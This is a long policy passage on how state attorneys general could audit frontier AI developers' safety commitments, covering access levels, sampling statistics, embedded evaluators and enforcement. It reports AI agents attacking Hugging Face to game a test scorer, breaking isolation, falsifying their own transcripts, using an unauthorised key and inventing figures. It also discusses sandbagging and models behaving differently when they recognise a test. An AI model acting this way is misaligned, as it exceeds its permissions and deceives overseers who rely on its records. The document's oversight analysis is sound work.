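The Hugging Face attack made this a practical concern. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of the final version could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but those tests were still done in preparation for a release. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to be one of the evaluators inside the companies. Still, its basic point is hard to dispute, since a model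 can cause harm on a company's own computers before anyone schedules a pre-release test.

Companies' documents may not make clear which internal models an audit should cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The risk in the internal cases is that a model gets around oversight. An auditor would have to ask which internal models OpenAI had included and why it had excluded the others.

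An auditor can use computing records to check whether the company's list of models is complete. Suppose the company's data centres could have performed 2 × 10^27 operations during the year, and records of customer use, known training runs and small experiments account for 88% of that. The remaining 12% is 2.4 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. Idle machines and repairs might explain the gap, but so might an undisclosed frontier model. The auditor should ask for the maintenance logs before suspecting that the company hid a model.

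### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves. The auditor's access increases with each level.

| Level | Time | Main access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
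| **AAL-2, moderate** | At least several months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision and computing records; interviews across the company | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | White-box access to all models; internal safety messages; authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
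| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that no verifier has thought of |

In January 2026 they rated the best existing work at AAL-1, and counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and suggested 2027 as the earliest date for the two higher levels. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

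AAL-1 is too low for an attorney general. An auditor at that level largely accepts the company's statements and cannot tell whether staff did what the documents describe, which is the main thing a compliance check has to establish. The conclusion in the AAL-2 row is close to what the office wants to know about the twenty exercises. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 about $1 million or more. The illustrative budget for the ten-person office allowed about $780,000 per developer. That is less than the AAL-2 estimate, but it might be enough because an office that checks one promise needs only part of the access in that row.

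AAL-2 also assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the office may not be able to rely on that. If an employee has reported a cover-up, the office has to consider that the samples may be false. Its legal powers partly compensate, because people who would mislead a consultant may hesitate to lie under oath.

### What "materials reasonably necessary" would cover

Legislators have tended to describe access in general terms. S10373, the New York State Senate bill that would require an annual check by a verifier, would entitle the verifier to everything the developer has sent to the state office under the law and to unredacted copies of the documents the developer has published. It would also entitle the verifier to "any other materials reasonably necessary" for the assessment.

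Test logs, minutes and version histories would easily qualify as "materials", but the word doesn't fit a private conversation with staff or a running model as well. A developer could argue that the verifier needs neither, because the task is to check compliance with the framework. The verifier might answer that checking a promise of effective safeguards requires trying to get past them. If the developer still refused access, the attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the report would probably be due long before a court decided.

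The bill would partly remedy this by requiring the state office to issue regulations by July 2028 stating how much access a verifier needs for "a meaningful assessment". The office could take most of its list from AAL-2: samples of original logs, decision records, computing records, interviews without managers present, and supervised use of the model. If the regulations also kept the general phrase, a verifier could ask for something that nobody had thought of in 2028. This would still fall short of AAL-3, because the verifier could pursue only what bears on the assessment, not any matter that seemed worrying.

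### Keeping the material safe

Developers have good reason to worry about outside access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and a small state office would probably be easier to steal from than the developer.

The weights are safest if they never leave the company. For sensitive records, the company can provide a reading room, where auditors read documents on computers with no internet connection and cannot make copies. For the model, it can offer supervised queries, in which the auditors write a test, watch a company engineer run it on the company's machines, and take away only the results. The company might show an especially sensitive document to only two members of the audit team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement.

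These arrangements also show the company what the auditors are doing. An engineer who runs the tests learns what the state suspects, and may be able to change the model's settings beforehand. The auditors could limit this by choosing tests at random on the day and confirming that they are testing the right checkpoint. A reading room is also a problem if the case goes to court, because the state needs the documents as evidence. The auditors could record a digital fingerprint of each important file, so that any later change would be obvious, and then demand a copy.

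A log of every file the auditors opened would help the company trace a leak, but the company's lawyers could also use it to see which messages interested the auditors. A neutral custodian could keep the log and release it only after a suspected leak. State auditors should also write their notes on the state's own machines, so that the company can't see what interests them.

Vetting should exclude people who might steal information or who have a conflict of interest. OpenAI has agreed to admit a team from Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, but it reviews and approves each member. If a developer had that power over an attorney general's auditors, it could reject the most capable ones. The state should do the background checks itself and let the developer object to a named person, with reasons. Vetting cannot stop an engineer from remembering a company's training methods in a later job, and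 confidentiality terms only partly address this risk.

Another objection is that the tests themselves carry risk. Testers often lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries. Reading rooms and vetting don't reduce this risk. The test environment has to be properly isolated, and someone who can stop the run has to watch it. A state that lacks the skill to build such an environment should use the developer's or an experienced contractor's.

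#### Weapons-related material

State staff may not be allowed to see some of the evidence. Under the federal Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody creates it. To read a test based on such information, an auditor would need a security clearance, which requires a federal sponsor. Federal agencies do clear some state officials, mainly for counter-terrorism and emergency work, but an administration that opposes state AI laws might be slow to grant clearances to the people enforcing them.

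The shortage goes beyond state governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers may lack the data or expertise for classified testing, and that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

An office whose staff lack security clearances can still check whether a developer followed its testing process. If a framework promises that a federal laboratory will test a model for nuclear-weapons risks, an ordinary auditor could confirm the test date, the model version and whether the result reached the people who approved the release, without seeing the test questions. To learn whether the questions were hard enough, the office would need a cleared specialist willing to give an unclassified opinion. The office would have to take much of that opinion on trust and might struggle to defend it in court. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology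 is not classified, so the state could set its own vetting rules for audits in that field.

### Evaluators by invitation

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies. On 12 September Altman pledged to give them "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which included a voluntary promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported.

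Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

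METR is a more convincing choice. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. This is the highest of three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators examine a narrow subject and need permission to publish. Stein and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers share access in stages to build up a set of trusted auditors, and Anthropic's tiers could work that way.

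OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each describe one of them, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about Apollo's access. The table compares these two agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

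| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Subject** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| **Access** | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Relevant code, data, checkpoints and available reasoning traces, for agreed claims and models | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
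| **Limits on publication** | Narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may request redactions of evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's other two assessors are METR, which will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire, which will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI says assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

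That is more than outsiders usually get, but less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors will investigate. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For an attorney general, the most important criticism is in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, where the blogger thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

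METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to that because it covers the company's practices. It looks like AAL-2 on the scale above, with a few features of AAL-3. Reuters reports that model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information are off limits, which keeps the work below AAL-3. The OpenAI pilots are harder to place. Their six-week length fits AAL-1, but Transluce will see transcripts and safety documents that an AAL-1 auditor might not.

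#### What the law would change

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners have authority because the bank does not choose them or negotiate what they may see, and because they report to an agency that can punish it. Anthropic chose METR and drew up the tiers, and no frontier law stops it from ending the arrangement.

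Evaluators invited by a developer can get access that an attorney general would find hard to match. Anthropic, for example, is encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. A company that receives a subpoena has its lawyers review every document and normally sends only what the subpoena requires. Invited evaluators can also use the models, which an ordinary demand for records does not cover.

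An attorney general could use the evaluators' reports to decide what to demand. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined to provide. Apollo generally cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the office could request an unredacted copy.

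If attorneys general did this often, companies might invite fewer evaluators or limit what evaluators can see. A law that required access would take that choice away from developers, and California's proposal for mandatory on-site verifiers might do this. Until then, an office that relies on voluntary evaluations should expect its information to be weakest for the companies with the most to hide.

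## Testing the evidence

Suppose the hypothetical company has admitted the state's auditors and given them its files for every release in 2028. The auditors want to know whether staff ran all twenty hacking exercises on each model before customers got it, and whether the models' safeguards work. They should first check that the files are complete, because if a model is missing, the files won't show whether staff skipped any of its tests.

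### The fieldwork

To check that the safety team's files are complete, the auditors need a list of the company's releases that doesn't come from that team. They can build one from invoices, customer announcements and server logs. If customers paid to use eleven models and the files cover ten, the auditors ask about the eleventh. They also look for gaps inside each file. If the company numbers its test runs in sequence and the log jumps from run 412 to run 431, someone has to account for the eighteen missing runs. Those runs may have crashed, or the model may have done something alarming in them.

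The auditors then select some decisions and trace each one through the records. To work forward from a test, they recount the score from the raw results, find the message that gave the score to the people approving the release, and check that the approval came later. This finds results that never reached a decision-maker. To work backward, they start with the version customers used and look for its tests, which finds releases that nobody tested properly. An auditor who started from the company's fifteen test logs might find nothing wrong with any of them, while one who started from the released model would look for twenty logs and discover that five were missing.

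Next, the auditors repeat some of the company's tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and time limits. Results vary from run to run, so the auditors should decide beforehand how large a difference calls for an explanation. Suppose the model completed an exercise in two of ten logged attempts but completes it in seven of ten when the auditors rerun it. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a rise that large only about 3.5% of the time, so the auditors should ask the company to explain it. But if they repeated forty exercises, they could see one or two rises that large by chance.

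The auditors should write their own attacks on the safeguards, because the company has probably already fixed the weaknesses its own attacks revealed. They should also try each attack on a copy of the model without safeguards. If that copy can't do what the attack asks for either, the failed attack is no evidence that the safeguards work. The auditors should log every attempt, including abandoned ones, and decide in advance when to stop, so that they can't stop as soon as the results suit them.

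Finally, the auditors compare this evidence with the interviews and the company's incident records. If an engineer mentions a test that is not in the files, they look for its log. An incident may also reveal a problem the tests missed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected behaviour by its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In one, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures, and presented invented ones as if they came from a legitimate source. An auditor who had found no dishonesty in that model's tests would have to explain the discrepancy, and should check whether the people approving the next release knew about the incident.

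An empty incident log is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

### What a clean sample can establish

A company may record hundreds of safety decisions a year, including test approvals, changes to filters and releases. Auditors rarely have time to trace them all, so they trace a random sample. Suppose they trace 59 decisions and find no breaches. If 5% of all the decisions were breaches, each one drawn would have a 95% chance of being breach-free, and the chance of finding no breaches in all 59 would be 0.95^59, or about 0.048. Because that is below 0.05, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 would be slightly too small, since 0.95^58 is about 0.051.

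With one breach among the 59, the upper limit on the breach rate rises to about 8%. The auditors would have needed a sample of 93, still with only one breach, to bring that limit below 5%.

A breach rate just under 5% would still mean nearly fifty breaches a year at a company that makes 1,000 decisions. If only one of those decisions was a breach, a sample of 59 would have about a 6% chance of including it, even if it was the release of a dangerous model. Auditors should therefore sample routine decisions and trace every major release. In the earlier example, five developers make thirty significant releases and updates a year between them, or about six each, which is few enough to trace in full.

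The same arithmetic applies to attacks on a safeguard. Suppose the auditors make 300 independent attempts to defeat it and all of them fail. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this bound.

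An attacker who tries 300 times against a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% bound also assumes that the auditors' attempts were independent. If they wrote thirty attacks and ran each one ten times, and the model responded the same way to every repeat, they in effect made only thirty attempts, and the upper bound is about 10%.

#### Attackers who learn

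Neither bound holds against an attacker who adapts, because the calculation treats every attempt as a random draw from one fixed collection of attacks. A real attacker studies why an attempt failed and changes the next one, so the chance of success can rise as the attack goes on. OpenAI gives considerable computing power to "auditor agents", AI systems that search for misbehaviour by modifying a task, observing how the model responds and adjusting their next attempt. Three hundred failures with familiar methods put no upper limit on how often an untried method would succeed, and an attacker who finds one that works can use it again.

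If a dishonest company knows that auditors check only releases, it can also keep a model change out of the audit by calling it an update. The 59 clean decisions would then be an accurate sample of the company's releases but would leave out the changes it called updates.

When the attackers in a test can adapt, auditors should report the attackers' effort as well as the result. "Three specialists failed to defeat the filter in four weeks, with $50,000 of computing" is more informative than "the success rate is below 1%", because a reader can judge whether a real attacker would have more time or money.

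#### Samples the developer chose

A random sample works because a breach is as likely to enter it as any other decision. Suppose a company made 500 decisions and 50 were breaches. A random sample of 59 would have much less than a 1% chance of containing none of them. But if the company picks the 59, it can choose only decisions that weren't breaches, and the auditors would learn nothing about the other 441.

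Even an honest company may supply an unrepresentative sample, because staff asked for "some typical files" may choose the ones that are easiest to understand, which are often the ones where everything went well. The auditors should ask for a complete list, keep a copy that the company cannot alter, and draw the sample themselves. They should collect the selected files soon afterwards, before anyone has time to revise them.

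### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how much a selected set of records can leave out, even when the developer cooperates. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and how the evidence changed during the work.

The team had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they concealed their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI chose the period the team would examine, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and at first planned for the team to spend two days in its offices.

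On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, each a record of one AI agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether the set was complete, the team took 100 random messages from a message board the agents had used without permission. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the team could match only three to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI matched six after a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

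METR asked for broader data after the first visit. OpenAI initially chose to continue with the smaller set, saying that the full data would take much more time to assemble. For the third visit, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The team learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a report written after the second visit would have missed this.

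Wijk and colleagues repeated the completeness check on the larger set of about 1,300 transcripts and could identify which agent produced 99 of 100 sampled messages. This gives 95% confidence that agents in the set produced at least about 95% of the messages. They put the figure at "well over 95%", which is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the records captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board.

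#### What the team concluded

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat. Stealing the answers was a secondary aim.

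Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an automated classifier labeled 97 as showing an interest in the scorer, though the team did not have time to check those labels in detail. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent decided not to take part.

A prosecutor would find this useful because it combines the sequence of events with the reasoning recorded at the time. It does not establish what OpenAI's staff knew or whether the company followed its safety framework, neither of which was among the seven questions.

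#### What it could not check

The team could not question the main model involved. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each data set. It interviewed nine researchers in some depth, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to prevent another one.

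Some of the evidence may also have been unreliable. The AI agents whose conduct was in question had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, a risk that ordinary audits associate with staff. The falsifications the team found were all small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out more subtle changes. Auditors examining such an incident should compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not reach.

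The AI agents that did much of the team's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the attacking agents' accounts of what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have caught it.

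A state auditor would do better to use a model from another source, but that could mean sending one developer's secrets to a rival's servers. Running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on the state's own machines would avoid both problems if the model was good enough. The auditor should still read a random sample of transcripts without any AI summary.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR and OpenAI worked out how to describe most redactions, and METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood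 by its conclusions.

One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that legislation might have to require it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR said a full investigation, including of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. An attorney general could require OpenAI to preserve the evidence for that long, but would need to find people to examine it.

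### A review of Anthropic's own analysis

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported that conclusion, rather than investigating an event.

| | Investigation at OpenAI | Review of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
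| **Time** | Six days on site; published four weeks after the agreement | About seven weeks from the start of the official review to the final drafts |
| **Main evidence** | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Anthropic's report, a non-public supplement, and correspondence |
| **Important gap** | The team could not query the main model | METR saw only summaries of follow-up conversations with staff |
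| **Developer's control over publication** | Could redact non-public information | Could redact sensitive information or veto publication; did neither |
| **Result** | An account of what the agents did and why | Agreement with Anthropic's conclusion, but not on Anthropic's evidence alone |

Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% or at 49% would have given the same answer.

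Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The accurate result was that 15 had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

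An auditor who copied Anthropic's summary into an audit report would have repeated the error and made it look independently confirmed. The auditor should start with the 16 original responses, count them, and read the follow-up messages before reading the company's account of them. METR could not do all of that because it knew about the follow-up conversations with the five employees only through summaries, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

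METR agreed that the risk was very low, even though Anthropic's evidence for that conclusion was poor. In its summary of the original review, METR explained that it relied on its own tests and on months of public use, which had produced no reports of the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. State auditors should likewise separate the findings that depend on the developer's work from those that don't.

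Reviews like this remain optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by thezvi.

### When the tests mislead

Auditors with complete records can still misjudge a model if they do not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. Suppose a model completes a hacking exercise in 5% of attempts. An auditor who tries once will probably report that the model can't do it. The chance of at least one success rises to about 40% with ten attempts and more than 99% with a hundred. Better methods may matter more than repetition, as the government testers of ChatGPT Agent found in 2025 when they built a working attack from two flaws they had dismissed.

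A model may also perform below its true ability on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that a model could do this in tests of dangerous abilities, either because people instructed it to or because it chose to, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Human instructions are easier for a state auditor to look for, because the auditor can demand the hidden instructions and training records for the version under test.

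#### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model called o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that part of the drop might come from models getting better at recognising tests. In a later post, OpenAI wrote that this recognition had already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

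Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model regards a situation as a test and makes a choice because of that. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, an omission criticised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An auditor would need that information to know how far to trust the other results.

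A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same change barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, although it had cheated very little in most of the environments designed to catch it.

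An OpenAI study found that models can look less safe than they are when they recognize a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

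The difference seems to depend partly on what a model thinks the test is about. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, in which case ignoring the warning might seem right. The study covered only six models, and its test cases matched the real cases only approximately. Still, an auditor cannot correct for a model's recognition that it is being tested by simply assuming that the true result is worse.

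More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, describes tests that models identified as tests about as often as they mistook real use for a test. OpenAI builds these tests from real conversations with identifying details removed. But for tasks that involve software tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

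Auditors can also compare test results with records of real use, which an attorney general may be able to demand. If a model respected warnings in 90% of real cases and 60% of test cases, the audit report should give both figures rather than their average. A distorted test may still be useful for comparing models, because in OpenAI's study, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use.

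#### Models that change before the report appears

An accurate audit can soon describe a model that few people still use. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May, but the assessment period ended on 16 March. METR's review of Anthropic's February report also appeared in May and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. thezvi notes that Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July.

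Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat it as out of date once an important assumption no longer holds. A finding about the hypothetical company's safeguards would lapse if the company retrained the model or changed the filters. Automated checks could alert the auditors to such a change, and the auditors could then repeat only the affected tests.

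Findings about a company's past conduct remain true after it withdraws the model. For example, auditors might establish that staff ran only fifteen of twenty exercises before a release in March 2028. The company should keep the tested version as well as the logs, so that someone can still run the other five.

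## From findings to enforcement

Suppose the state's auditors confirm in January 2029 that the hypothetical company released a model in March 2028 after running only fifteen of its twenty hacking exercises. The model completed seven of the fifteen, so it could have exceeded the company's limit of ten if the company had run the other five. The frontier laws let the attorney general's office sue over this, but they leave most of the steps before a lawsuit up to the office.

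| Step | Illinois | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's response** | The developer-retained auditor's report must explain each material deviation | No rule | No rule |
| **Correction deadline** | None | None | None |
| **Published summary** | The developer publishes one within 30 days of receiving its auditor's report | No rule | No rule |
| **Settlement** | No special rule | No special rule, but the office can use its general power to accept a written assurance | No special rule |
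| **Lawsuit** | Only the attorney general may sue | Only the attorney general may sue | Only the attorney general may sue |

The Illinois rules on responses and summaries apply to the audit that the developer commissions, not to an audit by the state's own staff or contractors.

### The company's reply

The office should send the company the facts, without legal conclusions, and give it perhaps three weeks to answer. The company might find the five missing logs on another server, which would save the state from filing a bad case. It might point to a clause that lets an executive approve a shorter test. A materially false answer could be a second violation, because the rule on misleading statements about a framework is not limited to public statements.

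None of the three laws gives a company time to correct a violation and avoid the penalty, but the office can still offer it. The office might give the company fourteen days to run the five exercises on the version it released, with a state engineer watching. If the model completes two, the total is nine and the company's rule would have allowed the release. The company could then argue for a small penalty, since all three laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation. If the model completes four, the total is eleven, and the company has spent ten months selling a model that its own rule would have blocked.

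The time limit for suing keeps running while the office negotiates. California normally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, and New York gives three. SB 53's penalty clause does not set a longer period, so the California deadline in this example would fall in March 2029, two months after the finding. Before granting any extra time, the office should ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the time limit during the talks.

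It makes sense to publish a summary after the company has run the missing exercises, because an earlier one could reveal to attackers what nobody had tested. The summary can give the finding and the company's response without describing the exercises. In Illinois, the developer writes the summary of its own audit. If the developer claimed full compliance and left out a material deviation its auditor had reported, the attorney general could sue over the summary as well.

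### A settlement with a monitor

An attorney general can use a settlement to obtain inspection rights that the frontier laws do not provide. The company might agree to send the complete test logs before each release for two years, let a state-contracted auditor use the model and question staff privately, and pay $500,000 for any release without complete logs. Because the company consents, the office avoids most of the constitutional problems with a compelled visit.

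In New York, the attorney general can accept a written "assurance of discontinuance" instead of suing. If the company breaks the assurance, proof of the breach counts as initial proof that the company violated the underlying law. In California, the attorney general's office would more often ask a judge to sign an agreed judgment, which the court can enforce.

The state should choose the monitor. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, PwC, found the controls effective from February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. The settlement should also specify which records the monitor must check, because a general instruction to assess the company's programme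 could produce another report like PwC's.

### Turning an audit into evidence

If the talks fail, the attorney general has to prove in court that the company was a large frontier developer, that its framework required the twenty exercises, and that it released the model without running them. The state generally has to show that each of these is more likely true than not.

The company's logs and messages are the easiest evidence to use, since courts generally let one side use the other's own statements against it. The state still has to show that each file is what the state says it is. The auditors should keep a custody record that shows who copied each file, when and from which system, gives the file's digital fingerprint at that moment, and lists everyone who has held it since. If an entry is missing, the court may still admit the file, but the company can suggest that someone altered it.

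The audit report is harder to use as evidence because it is an out-of-court statement, or hearsay, and a judge may refuse to admit its conclusions unless the people who reached them testify. The state's contract with an audit firm should therefore require named members of the team to be available as witnesses for several years, even if they leave the firm.

#### Who counts as an expert

An auditor who counted fifteen logs can describe what they found, but testimony that the missing exercises would have revealed a dangerous ability is expert opinion, and the judge has to decide whether to allow it. Illinois and New York courts ask whether a new scientific method is generally accepted in its field. California applies a similar test to new techniques, and its judges also exclude speculative opinions.

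AI evaluation has few generally accepted methods, so the company could call its own specialist to testify that the state's testers used unrealistic tools, or that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. The attorney general would be wise to rest the case on what the company promised and did, and to use expert evidence mainly to show how severe the lapse was.

#### The auditor's notes

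The other side in a lawsuit can usually obtain a witness's working papers. The Illinois General Assembly exempted auditors' notes and work papers from public-records requests, but that does not protect them from discovery. The company will ask for failed runs, test code and drafts. If an early draft called the missing exercises a minor slip and a state lawyer asked for stronger wording, the company's lawyers will read both versions aloud. An expert who advises the lawyers but never testifies can usually keep notes confidential, so the office should hire someone other than the auditor to advise its lawyers.

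#### An opinion is not a violation

A court can disagree with an auditor's conclusion, whether the audit report is favourable or unfavourable. The Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied", but the penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply" with its framework. A company that skipped one test in fifty might therefore get a favourable report and still owe a penalty. A judge might also reject the reading of the framework on which an unfavourable report relies.

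Missing records also leave room for doubt, because staff may have run the tests and lost the logs. The state's case would be stronger if computing records showed no activity when the tests were due, if a tester confirmed under oath that nobody ran them, or if an engineer had written a message postponing them until after the launch. An estimate from a random sample would not be enough, since the state has to prove that the company broke a particular promise.

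### Small penalties

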